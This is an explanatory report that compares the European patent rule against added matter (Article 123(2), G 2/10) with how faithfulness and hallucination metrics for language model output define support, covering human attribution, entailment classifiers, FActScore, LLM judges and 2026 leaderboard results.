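# Patent added-matter tests as a standard for detecting unsupported additions in model outputs

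## The patent rule against added matter and the problem of unsupported model output

In patent law, added matter is content that an applicant adds to an application after filing and that goes beyond what it contained on the filing date. Patent offices forbid it, so their examiners routinely have to decide whether an amended application contains more than the original did. People who evaluate language models make a similar decision when they judge whether a model that summarises a report or answers questions from a set of documents has kept to that material. Patent offices have argued over their version of the problem for decades and have recorded the arguments. Whether the resulting tests can also work as criteria for model output is an open question, because the two situations are only partly alike.

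A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. To get one, an applicant files an application, which is mostly prose. *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (Jiang, Sun and Goetz, 2026) describes its two main parts. The patent claims are numbered sentences that define the legal scope of the protection. The description explains the invention and sets out specific versions of it, called embodiments, usually with reference to drawings. In the paper's collection of 9,433 granted patents, the average document has about 11,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which the patent claims make up about 1,600.

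An examiner, a technically trained official at the patent office, compares the application with earlier publications and sends the applicant any objections. The applicant can argue back or amend the text, often by narrowing a patent claim so that it no longer covers something already known. Leo, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection*, gathered 7,385 such exchanges from US applications that later went to appeal. Nearly two thirds of the changes modified an existing claim, and the typical modification altered about 7% of the claim's characters, so a dispute over added matter can depend on a couple of words.

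The European Patent Office (EPO) decision that matters most here began with the Scripps Research Institute's application for a patent on DNA molecules that cut RNA at chosen sites. Scripps amended its patent claims to exclude certain sequences, and in February 2007 the examining division refused the application, partly because the original text gave no basis for the exclusions. Scripps appealed to the Boards of Appeal, the EPO's judicial bodies. When the Boards differ on a point of law, one of them can refer it to the Enlarged Board of Appeal, and the Board hearing the Scripps case referred a question in June 2010. The Enlarged Board answered in the European Patent Office's *Decision of the Enlarged Board of Appeal dated 30 August 2011* (2012), which lawyers cite as G 2/10.

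### Article 123(2) and its purposes

The rule against added matter is Article 123(2) of the European Patent Convention, the treaty under which the European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents. It forbids any amendment that leaves an application, or a granted patent, with "subject-matter which extends beyond the content of the application as filed". The application as filed means the description, patent claims and drawings as they stood on the filing date.

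Lawyers usually give two reasons for the rule. One is that the applicant should get no unwarranted advantage. An office judges whether an invention is new against what was public before the filing date, so an applicant who could add an improvement two years later and keep the old date would win protection for something the application did not contain on that date. The phrase "unwarranted advantage" comes from G 1/93, a decision of the European Patent Office's Enlarged Board, which treated the phrase with some reserve in its later decision G 2/10. G 1/93 dealt with a patent owner who could neither keep nor remove a feature added before grant. The feature could not stay because it was added matter, and removing it would have widened the protection, which the next paragraph of the same article forbids. To relieve such owners, the Board accepted that an undisclosed feature need not count as added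 matter if it only limits the protection and makes no technical contribution. In G 2/10, the Board declined to read that concession as a change to the general test. An examiner applying the rule looks only at content, not at whether the applicant would gain an advantage.

The other reason is legal certainty for third parties. A competitor who reads a published application and designs a product around it needs to know that the eventual patent will not extend beyond the original text. In the G 2/10 proceedings, Scripps and outside commentators raised this point, each arguing that the amendments at issue left third parties no worse off.

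### The gold standard

The Convention does not say how to determine the "content" of an application. The Enlarged Board defined it in G 3/89 and G 11/91, two rulings published in 1993 on the correction of errors. The Board restated the definition in G 2/10 and noted that it had become the "gold" standard for assessing any amendment. An applicant may amend only "within the limits of what a skilled person would derive directly and unambiguously" from all the original documents together. The skilled person may draw on common general knowledge, but the derivation must be objective and made as of the filing date.

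Each phrase does some work, which an invented example makes easier to see. Suppose an application describes a sensor that runs on a battery.

- "A skilled person" is a notional reader with ordinary competence in the technical field. What the inventor privately had in mind does not count, and neither does a layperson's failure to follow the text.
- "Derive" means that the content need not appear in so many words. The Enlarged Board accepts implicit disclosure, which is content that nobody wrote down but that follows clearly and unambiguously from what is written. A skilled reader of the sensor application learns that the battery delivers direct current.
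- "Directly and unambiguously" is the demanding part. An amendment to "rechargeable battery" fails even if most such sensors have one, because a disposable battery fits the original just as well. The Enlarged Board also rejected what it called "so-called rules of logic". An application that mentions batteries in general and one lithium cell in particular does not, for that reason alone, disclose every other battery in between.
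- Common general knowledge is what the skilled person knows without looking it up. It serves to understand the text. A fact does not enter the application merely because every engineer knows it.
- The words "objectively" and "relative to the date of filing" shut out hindsight. If the field later settles on one kind of battery, the old text does not change its meaning.
- "The whole of these documents" lets support come from the description, the patent claims or a drawing, so an amendment does not fail merely because the sentence next to it is silent.

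G 2/10 also expresses the test as a requirement that the amendment give the skilled person no new technical information. The Boards have developed more specific tests for particular kinds of amendment, including the novelty test, a check of whether the content an amendment creates would be new compared with the original. They treat these tests as aids, according to *CLR II E 1.3.1 Gold standard*, xepc.eu's copy of a chapter of the Office's case-law digest. An aid may help an examiner reach a result, but it should never lead to a different result from the gold standard.

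### Unsupported content in model output

A language model told to stay within a source sometimes adds to it anyway. Output without such additions is usually called faithful, or grounded. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, count an output as consistent with its source if all its factual elements trace back to that source. Working at the travel company Expedia, they tested automatic scoring on summaries of customer-service chats, summaries of reviews, and property descriptions.

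They distinguish outputs that contradict the source from outputs that add something the source gives no means of checking. To test their scoring methods, they had a model produce both kinds of error from correct sentences. One correct summary gave the total charge for a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. The contradicting version changed the figure to 899.50, while the adding version kept the right figure and said it was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14. Another correct summary, of a review, said a hotel was within walking distance of the beach. The contradicting version said it was a short drive away, and the adding version added that there was a farmers' market there every Saturday morning.

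The iPhone remark may well be true, but it isn't in the chat. Conversely, if the agent in the chat quoted the wrong price, a summary that repeats that price is faithful but false. A fact-checker who relies on outside sources will therefore pass some statements that a faithfulness check should fail, and fail some that it should pass.

Some additions are harmless, or even what the user wanted. Jing and colleagues let the model writing the property descriptions add expressive adjectives of its own, but their scoring instructions penalized adjectives with no basis in the data. As a result, the LLM judges (language models prompted to grade another model's output) marked down acceptable text, and the researchers concluded that the instructions should vary with the use. Patent law has no explicit category for harmless additions, but the word "technical" in the gold standard probably exempts some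 of them, since calling a sensor "charming" gives an engineer no new information.

The added-matter test does not distinguish contradictions from other unsupported additions. The figure of 899.50 dollars cannot be derived from the chat, and the farmers' market cannot be derived from the reviews, so an examiner would object to both on the same ground. An evaluator who wants to know which kind of error a model makes has to record that separately. The test also disregards whether new content is true, as a faithfulness check should. An applicant cannot get an amendment allowed by proving that it is correct.

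### How the terms match

| Patent law | Model evaluation | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Application as filed | Source | Close for one fixed document. A web search or a long conversation has no filing date, so the evaluator has to fix one. |
| Amended application | Output | Loose. An amendment edits the original, while an output is usually a new text and often a shorter one. |
| Skilled person | Reader | The law prescribes the reader. An evaluator has to choose one. |
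| Common general knowledge | Background knowledge | Close, if the evaluator keeps the restriction that it explains the source and adds nothing to it. |
| Added matter | Statements that the source does not support | Close, with contradictions included. |
| Examiner and Boards of Appeal | Human annotator or LLM judge | Loose. Most evaluations have no appeal and no published reasons. |

The reasons for the rule apply only partly to model output. The argument from unwarranted advantage does not really apply, because a model gains no early filing date by inventing a detail. The argument from certainty does, because someone who acts on a summary without opening the source is in much the same position as a competitor who relies on a published application. Patent practice is strict partly to guard against applicants who stand to gain financially from a late addition, so an evaluator of travel summaries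 might reasonably use a less strict test.

### Applications that models draft

Patent drafting is the one activity in which added matter and unsupported model output both occur in the same document. An inventor normally writes an informal disclosure covering the problem, the core idea, how it works and some figures, and a patent attorney turns that into patent claims and a description. Attorneys now use language models for this step. Best's *AI-Assisted Patent Drafting*, an introduction for European patent attorneys, lists a model's ability to suggest further technical details and alternative embodiments as a benefit, provided the attorney checks them. IPKat's *Use of AI in the patent industry*, a blog article of October 2025, focuses on the danger of such additions. It cites an Australian application whose background section still contains the model's notice that its last knowledge update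 was in September 2021. A proofreader can catch such a notice, but the article treats invented facts and data that look right as the greater danger.

In a clear example from *PatentAgentBench*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft a patent application for a way of recycling seed wafers of aluminium gallium nitride, a semiconductor. The disclosure described cutting a thicker middle wafer, regrowing crystal on both sides to cover the exposed cracks, and using the wafer again. It contained no measurements. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol kept to that sequence. MiniMax-M3 added cutting pitches of 900 and 500 micrometres, and stated that the wafer did not fracture and that a further 200 micrometres of growth had covered the cracks completely. For fidelity to the disclosure, GPT-5.6-Sol's draft scored 1.0 and MiniMax-M3's scored 0.0.

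If an attorney filed the second draft, those numbers would not violate Article 123(2), because they would be part of the application as filed. The applicant could later rely on them to support an amendment. The rule would even prevent an inventor who later ran the experiment and measured something else from adding the real result to the application. Invented data may well be penalized under other parts of patent law, but the added-matter rule only limits what can be added to the filed text and does not require that text to be true.

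The model's numbers still add to what the inventor disclosed. To catch them, an evaluator has to apply the test one step earlier, comparing the draft application with the inventor's disclosure. When a model later amends the filed application, the evaluator compares the amendment with the application as filed, which already contains the invented numbers. The same statement can therefore get a different verdict at each step.

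Some benchmarks for patent work come close to applying the added-matter rule. Hu and colleagues penalise unsupported content in drafts, and their prompt for replies to examiners lists added matter among the issues to address. The corresponding prompt in *PatRe* (2026), a benchmark of exchanges between examiners and applicants, includes a "No-New-Matter Rule" ("new matter" is the American term), but this is an instruction to the model that writes the reply. *IPBench* (2025) uses an LLM judge to look for elements in patent claims that the disclosed embodiments do not support. *Pat-DEVAL* (Yoo and Pan, 2026) has an LLM judge take the role of the skilled person and compare a generated description with the scientific paper behind it, element by element. However, it tests for enablement, a US requirement that a skilled reader be able to reproduce the invention from the text, and a description can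 pass that test because of details the model made up.

Other scoring methods miss added matter. Leo and colleagues score amendments on five measures, including whether the edit changes the feature the examiner objected to, how large it is compared with the real amendment, and how many stock phrases it contains. None of the five checks the new wording against the original description, so a model could insert an unsupported feature and still score well. Jiang and colleagues generated disclosures from granted patents and had patent professionals rate them separately for unsupported content and contradiction, which is the right distinction. However, they used those ratings only for the disclosures and scored the models' drafts against the granted patents. The patents average about 11,200 tokens and the disclosures about 1,200. Some of the difference is legal form and repetition, but a draft will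 still score higher if it correctly guesses a detail of the patent that the disclosure left out.

All of this is limited to patent tasks. As of December 2026, no published evaluation appears to use the added-matter doctrine as a standard for model output in general.

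## What current faithfulness metrics count as supported

Evaluators mostly score faithfulness in one of four ways. They ask trained people to judge the output, run a classifier over it, split it into statements and count the supported ones, or prompt a language model to grade it. Each method has its own definition of "supported", and some of these definitions leave a lot to the judge. An invented example makes the differences easier to see. The source is a short product note:

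> The sensor measures soil moisture and runs on a battery. In one version, a lithium cell powers it for two years. The housing is watertight.

A model summarises it as follows:

> The sensor measures soil moisture. It runs on a rechargeable battery for two years. Its housing keeps out water. Happy gardening!

The summary describes the battery as rechargeable, which is not in the note. It also applies the two-year figure to the sensor in general, while the note gives it only for the lithium version. A patent examiner would probably object to both changes.

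### Human attribution standards

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful definition. Under its standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a source P supports a sentence S if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, S".

Annotators first read the output without the source and decide whether they can tell what it means. For example, "It runs on a rechargeable battery" has no definite meaning until the reader replaces "it" with "the sensor". Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this stage because annotators who can see it tend to forgive unclear wording. If the output makes sense, the annotators then see the source and accept the output only if they can clearly infer every part of it directly from the source. They reject outputs with misleading wording,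 missing context or slightly altered details. Five annotators judge each output, and the majority decides.

In the example, "according to the note, the sensor runs on a rechargeable battery for two years" is wrong, so the whole summary fails. If the model had left out "rechargeable", the verdict would depend on "for two years". The instruction about missing context suggests rejecting the summary, but some annotators might well accept it. "Happy gardening!" contains no claim, and Rashkin and colleagues left such sentences to later work.

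AIS is fairly close to the gold standard. Both require that a notional reader get the content directly from the text. But the gold standard's reader, the skilled person, knows the technical field, while AIS does not specify what its reader, the generic hearer, knows. Annotators could also flag a source as too hard because it required expert knowledge, and then skip it. That removes the kind of document for which patent law needs the skilled person.

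AIS permits some inference. If a source gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, it supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues treat another calculation as a hard case. A source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the output says that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To check this, the reader has to add the times and also know that these three films make up the trilogy, which not everyone knows. Annotators have instructions to make no further assumptions, but these don't settle whether relying on that knowledge counts as an assumption.

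### Entailment classifiers

A source entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the source is. Researchers have long trained models to sort pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neither. A faithfulness classifier adapts this idea to check a sentence against a source. It returns a label or a number, usually between 0 and 1, and the sentence counts as "supported" if the number is above some cut-off. The labelled pairs in the training data determine what the classifier accepts. If the people who labelled them accepted a small inference, the classifier probably will too, and users have no written rule for where the limit is.

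MiniCheck and HHEM, both in use by 2024, are the best-known early verifiers. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how later systems developed. Some, such as ClearCheck-8B, write out their reasoning before giving a label. HallOumi-8B labels all the sentences of a response together, and the ContextCheck model reads each sentence along with those before it. The paper compares verifiers of about eight billion parameters on 14 standard test sets using Macro F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms for each class and then averages the classes, so a verifier can't score well by passing everything. The ContextCheck model averaged 73.5 out of 100, and the best earlier system averaged 72.8. Verifiers of this size therefore still make many mistakes in 2026, even on single sentences.

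Suppose a classifier scores the four sentences of the sensor summary 0.98, 0.41, 0.93 and 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.5, the second sentence fails, as it should, but the score doesn't identify the word that caused the failure. The fourth sentence, the farewell, also fails, because a classifier that returns only a degree of support has no category for sentences that need no support.

An evaluator can also score the whole summary at once, in which case the supported sentences may keep the score above the cut-off despite an unsupported one. Vectara, which developed HHEM, uses whole-summary scores for its public leaderboard and treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination, the usual word for unsupported or false content. If the score is read as a probability, a summary passes when it is more likely than not to be faithful, which is much less strict than the patent test's "directly and unambiguously".

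Long sources cause a separate problem because the first version of HHEM could read only 512 tokens at once. Jing and colleagues therefore cut long sources into overlapping segments, scored the output against each one and kept the highest score. A statement that needs one sentence from the first page and another from the tenth will score badly against every segment. A classifier used this way can't apply the gold standard's rule that support may come from the whole of the documents.

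### Decomposition

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split an output into short statements, each with one piece of information, and check them one by one. The score for one output is a simple fraction:

score = supported statements ÷ all statements

A model's score is the average over its outputs, excluding refusals. Min and colleagues developed the method on biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia. They wanted a unit smaller than the sentence because the average ChatGPT sentence in their data contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

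The sensor summary contains five statements:

1. The sensor measures soil moisture.
2. The sensor runs on a battery.
3. The battery is rechargeable.
4. The battery lasts two years.
5. The housing keeps out water.

The third statement has no support. If the annotator accepts the fourth, the score is 4/5, or 0.80, and otherwise it is 3/5, or 0.60. If the splitter lists the farewell as a sixth statement, the annotator will mark it as irrelevant, but Min and colleagues' figures include irrelevant statements in the total. A score of 0.80 would then fall to 0.67.

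The method doesn't define support precisely enough to settle the fourth statement. Min and colleagues assume that whether a source supports a statement is "undebatable", that all statements matter equally, and that the source doesn't conflict with itself. They chose biographies partly because dates and occupations come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. With technical documents, whether the source supports a statement is often debatable, which is largely why patent offices need a test.

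A summary can also score highly despite serious errors. Suppose a model summarises a medicine leaflet in 20 statements and the leaflet supports 18 of them. The score is 18/20, or 0.90, whether the two unsupported statements concern the colour of the box and the number of tablets in it, or the maximum dose and a warning about pregnancy. The score is also the same whether the model contradicted the leaflet or added something the leaflet doesn't mention.

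The score is easy to raise without correcting either error. If the model adds ten trivial statements that the leaflet supports, the score rises from 18/20, or 0.90, to 28/30, or 0.93. If the splitter instead cuts each of the 18 supported statements in two and leaves the two unsupported ones whole, the same text scores 36/38, or 0.95. A summary that consists of one supported statement scores 1.00, because the method measures precision and ignores omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. Splitting can also hide an unsupported combination of facts, because each fact may pass on its own even though the original sentence should not.

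Averaging over outputs also hides how errors are distributed. Two models could each write ten 20-statement summaries and average 0.90, one by making two unsupported statements in every summary and the other by writing nine fully supported summaries and inventing the tenth. If a summary passes only when every statement is supported, the first model passes none of the ten and the second passes nine. Patent law is similarly all-or-nothing, since an examiner who finds one added feature objects to the amendment however well the original supports the rest. The average is a reasonable way to track whether a model is improving, but it is poor evidence that someone can rely on a particular summary.

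### LLM judges with a rubric

FACTS Grounding, built at Google, is the best-known benchmark that uses LLM judges (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). It has 1,719 prompts, half of them private. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a user request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. A response passes if the prompt supports every statement in it that needs support. A single unsupported statement that carries information is enough to fail it.

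The rubric's wording matters because it is the judge's only definition of support. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven versions on 402 human-labelled responses and kept the best one for each of their three judge models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did best with a strict version, which requires the judge to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, and to quote a passage that fully entails any sentence it labels supported. A sentence without "straightforward, indisputable evidence" is unsupported, and the judge may not use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial".

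Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with a shorter version of the instructions, under which the judge goes through the sentences and rejects any that contradict the evidence or that it cannot verify. This version doesn't mention world knowledge, so the published score averaged results from judges whose instructions differed on one of the points that patent law treats most carefully.

Under the strict rubric, a judge should mark the first and third sentences of the sensor summary as supported, the second as unsupported and the farewell as not needing support. The summary fails, as it does under AIS, but the evaluator can also see from the labels where and why. If the summary left out "rechargeable", the result would again depend on the two years, and the rubric would favour rejection because the note ties them to one version.

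However, models can still judge leniently when given strict instructions. GPT-4o accepted as grounded 32% of the responses that people had labelled ungrounded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%, each with its best rubric.

FACTS Grounding has a second check, which fails responses that are faithful to the source but too vague to be useful. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company faced challenges which affected its revenue. Failing such responses lowered the models' scores by one to five points. The added-matter rule has no equivalent check, because an examiner doesn't assess whether an amendment is informative.

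The prompt writers were told to avoid requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. This restriction makes the benchmark easier to score but removes many of the cases where a definition of permitted inference would matter.

### Disagreement over definitions

These differences are typical of the field. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 evaluations from 2019 to 2024 in which people checked model output for hallucinations. The definitions of hallucination varied in three respects.

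The surveyed papers differed in their criterion, meaning what evaluators compared the output with. Most used the input, seven used outside knowledge, and the survey could not establish what 11 used. The papers also differed in granularity. Twenty-four treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, 12 used a yes-or-no label, 20 distinguished several types or degrees, and 11 were unclear.

The remaining difference, the standard of verifiability, matters most for added matter. Under one standard, an output is wrong only if it contradicts the source, and under the other, it is wrong if the source can't confirm it. The farmers' market that a model added to a hotel review would be an error only under the second. Schmidtová and colleagues found that papers were generally vague about which standard they used, so two studies with the same error rate may have counted different things as errors.

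Five of the evaluations gave no definition, and only six gave annotators examples. One set of instructions required the worse of two labels "even if there is one stuff that is not correct". Another, for hospital discharge notes, counted missing information as an error, which no added-matter test would do.

Even the standard terms have shifted. Jing and colleagues call contradictions "intrinsic" and uncheckable additions "extrinsic". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines intrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the input, including content the input doesn't support, and extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data. It separates both from factuality, which is correctness about the world. The iPhone remark in the booking summary is thus extrinsic on the older definition but probably intrinsic on the newer one, since the chat doesn't support the comparison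 and the training data may well support it. Only intrinsic hallucination, as *HalluLens* defines it, bears on whether an output stays within a source, and the benchmark's three new tests all measure extrinsic hallucination.

Researchers who evaluate models have no body with the authority to settle the definition for all of them, as the Enlarged Board could for patent examiners.

### Where the leaderboards stand in 2026

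*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a second version of FACTS Grounding, which kept the prompts, replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly revised the rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and the newer Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. In March 2026, Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%.

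These numbers look low partly because one bad statement fails a whole response. If every response had 20 statements and errors were independent, a pass rate of 74% would mean about 98.5% of statements were supported. The numbers also depend heavily on the judges. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly 14 points above the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second version. The preview may have differed a little from the final model, but most of the gap probably comes from the change of judges. The new judges are also far from perfect, with a Macro F1 of about 65 on 320 responses labelled by people.

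Vectara's leaderboard measures summaries with HHEM. A May 2026 snapshot in CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Haiku is smaller and generally weaker than Opus, so the ranking doesn't simply follow general ability.

Vectara also runs a leaderboard with an LLM judge called FaithJudge, whose prompt includes examples of errors annotated by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) covers three models that Cheng and colleagues tested as well:

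| Model | Responses that fail FACTS Grounding, second version | Hallucination rate under FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 6.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | 6.26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | 11.94% |

The failure rates differ by a factor of four or five. The tasks are different, and FACTS Grounding also fails responses that don't answer the question, so neither column is necessarily wrong. A hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. All of these results predate the models leading laboratories released in the second half of 2026.

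### What the definitions leave open

The gold standard gives examiners at least some guidance on background knowledge, inference, combinations and the burden of proof, which settles doubtful cases. The four families of metrics cover these points unevenly.

| Family | Permitted background knowledge | Treatment of inference | Combinations | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attribution (AIS) | No "further assumptions", but the knowledge of the generic hearer is undefined | Direct inference and some arithmetic, with no stated limit | Annotators judge the output as a whole, without a rule for facts from different parts of the source | Doubtful cases should fail, but the required level of confidence is open |
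| Entailment classifiers | Whatever the training labels happened to allow | Also learned from the labels, with no written rule | Depends on whether the evaluator scores sentences or whole outputs, and on how the source is cut up | A numerical cut-off, such as 0.5, with no legal or practical standard behind it |
| Decomposition (FActScore) | Unspecified | Unspecified, because support is assumed to be beyond debate | Unchecked once the output is in pieces | Unspecified for doubtful statements |
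| LLM judge (FACTS Grounding, first version) | "Truly trivial" knowledge in one rubric, no rule in another | The strict rubric requires full entailment, but the prompts avoid complex reasoning | The strict rubric lets the judge join several passages, without saying when they belong together | Doubtful sentences fail under the strict rubric, though judges often pass them |

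## Fixing the source, the reader and the meaning of the output

Checking whether a source supports a statement requires first deciding which text counts as the source, who its assumed reader is, and what the statement means. Evaluators of language models often leave these decisions to the software or to each annotator. Patent law has a clear rule for choosing the source and a workable one for choosing the reader. The case law is split on how to interpret the amended text, and the EPO's Enlarged Board is now considering the question.

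### Which text counts as the source

An examiner compares an amendment with the whole application as originally filed, including passages far from the amended one.

The date matters whenever a text describes something that can change. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a news report about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, then aged 75. Its writer counts him among five men who have completed the career grand slam (winning all four major tournaments) and adds that Rory McIlroy could do the same. McIlroy did it in 2025. A summary written today that puts Nicklaus among six men is correct, but the report does not support it. Web pages change without notice, so an evaluator needs a saved copy.

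A dispute over coated steel strip shows why the whole text should be taken into account. POSCO, a steelmaker, opposed a patent owned by ArcelorMittal, another steelmaker. In the interim decision *T 0873/24* (2026), an EPO Board of Appeal quotes two passages from one page of the application as filed. According to the first, the weight ratio of titanium to nitrogen should be above 3.42. The second, about ten lines later, mentions a ratio above 3.42 without specifying what kind. ArcelorMittal argued that the second passage stood alone and therefore disclosed a ratio with no unit. The Board disagreed, because the second passage only explains the purpose of the ratio in the first.

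Suppose a retrieval system, which searches a collection and passes the most relevant extracts to a model, has stored those two passages separately and returns only the second. The model answers that the ratio must exceed 3.42. This answer is faithful to the extract almost word for word, but it omits the unit given in the full document. If the model instead adds "by weight" from memory, the full document supports the answer but the extract doesn't.

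The extracts are the right source for comparing models, since a model can't be blamed for text it never received. To decide whether users can rely on the whole system, the evaluator needs the full documents, because a user doesn't care whether the model or the search step lost the unit. Running both comparisons also helps locate the fault, because an answer that passes against the extract but fails against the full document points to the search step.

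If software cuts off the end of a long document before the model reads it, the evaluator must again choose whether the source is the whole document or only the part the model received. The evaluator must also decide whether the source includes images. A patent amendment can be based on a drawing, and a chart in an annual report is likewise part of the report. But a judge that receives only the report's text will mark a number the model read from the chart as invented.

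The source is harder to fix in a conversation because the text keeps growing. A reasonable equivalent of the filing date is the moment before each reply, so the source is everything the user has supplied by then, including documents and corrections. It should exclude the model's own earlier replies. Otherwise, a detail the model invents in its second reply will count as support for its fifth, much as invented measurements become usable once an attorney has filed them.

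In patent law, an applicant can split a divisional application off from an earlier one and keep the earlier date, but the divisional may not go beyond the content of the application it came from. The steel patent came from a divisional of a divisional, so the Board had three original texts to consider, and all three defined the ratio by weight. Similarly, if an AI agent reads a report, takes notes and answers from the notes, checking the answer against the notes isn't enough, because the notes may already contain the error.

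### Who is reading

The steel case shows both sides of the rule that the skilled person's common general knowledge may explain a text but not add to it.

A metallurgist knows that titanium and nitrogen combine one atom to one atom, and that a titanium atom weighs about 3.42 times as much as a nitrogen atom. This knowledge lets the reader explain the figure of 3.42 already on the page as the weight ratio at which there is just enough titanium to bind all the nitrogen.

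ArcelorMittal also argued that metallurgists customarily work in weight percent, so nobody would think of another unit when reading the amended patent claim. The Board rejected this argument. Common use of weight percent makes that reading likely but doesn't exclude other units, and ArcelorMittal had not proved that the field never uses them. Only one of the documents it cited contained a titanium-to-nitrogen ratio, and that document stated that its percentages were by weight, so its author had not relied on the custom.

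The "generic hearer" in Attributable to Identified Sources, the human attribution standard, has no such rule. Ding and colleagues object that real annotators differ in culture and expertise, and that instructions rarely specify how much common sense they may use. In their example, the Nicklaus report says that he put on a green jacket in 1963, younger than anyone before him, and had six by 1986. A model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. An annotator who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will judge the summary fully supported, while one who doesn't will notice that it names a tournament the extract never mentions.

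Ding and colleagues built VeriGray, a benchmark of labelled summary sentences, to separate such cases from plain invention. In its definitions, D is the source document, E is outside knowledge about the world, and s is the sentence. D ⊨ s means D entails s, ¬s means s is false, and E ∪ D means E and D combined.

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D | A summary merges two reported facts about a jet: the date someone shot it down and the day officials opened its flight recorder |
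| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, without such an equivalent for every part | The document describes an earlier championship awarded without bidding, and the summary says the latest award is "not the first" |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The document has José Aldo defending a boxing-style title for the eighth time, and the summary gives the eighth defence to his opponent |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | Five holes-in-one in a day equalled a record, and the summary says one player equalled it with two |
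| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | The green jacket |
| Ambiguous | Different readings receive different labels | A factory "relocated … due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where the year may date the protests or the move |
| No-Fact | s has no factual content | An offer to provide more information |

Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of the language from E and treat vocabulary, grammar and ordinary conventions of use as part of every document. They also assume that D and E never conflict, which the definitions require. In standard logic a contradictory set of sentences entails every sentence, so if the document contained a factual error, any invention the document didn't rule out would qualify as Out-Dependent. No annotator would reason like that, but the assumption leaves the labels without a rule for sources that are wrong, such as the chat in which an agent quotes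 the wrong price.

Ding and colleagues took documents from an earlier benchmark, FaithBench, and removed those that contradicted themselves. They kept the benchmark's model summaries and added new ones from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries and 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students in language processing labelled the sentences. They searched the web for outside facts and provided a link to a reliable page for every Out-Dependent label. Five LLM judges then flagged possible mistakes among the clearer cases for the students to review.

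The students found 76% of the sentences faithful (63% explicitly), about 14% unfaithful, about 8% Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% Ambiguous. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful and another 15% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, so its error rate is about 6% if only unfaithful sentences count as errors and about 21% if all three groups do. Many evaluations have no written rule for this choice.

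Ding and colleagues also tested how well automatic detectors find the unfaithful sentences. The table below shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful sentences that a detector passes and the share of unfaithful sentences that it catches. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
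| GPT-5 with retrieval | 81.4% | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.9% | 64.8% | 62.8% |
| Lynx 70B | 67.2% | 40.8% | 54.4% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 61.8% | 27.9% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2% | 23.0% | 86.8% |

MiniCheck's figures imply that it passed about 96% of the faithful sentences but also nearly three quarters of the unfaithful ones. The calculation leaves out every Out-Dependent, Ambiguous and No-Fact sentence, so these results cover only the easier part of the benchmark. When Ding and colleagues asked the general-purpose models to assign all seven labels, the models missed most Out-Dependent sentences and usually called them faithful. Retrieval made GPT-5's Out-Dependent labels more precise but didn't help it find more of the cases. Even this result probably overstates the benefit of retrieval, since the system searched the same web pages that the annotators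 had saved. Newer models may well do better, but their greater background knowledge doesn't help them notice that the document left something out.

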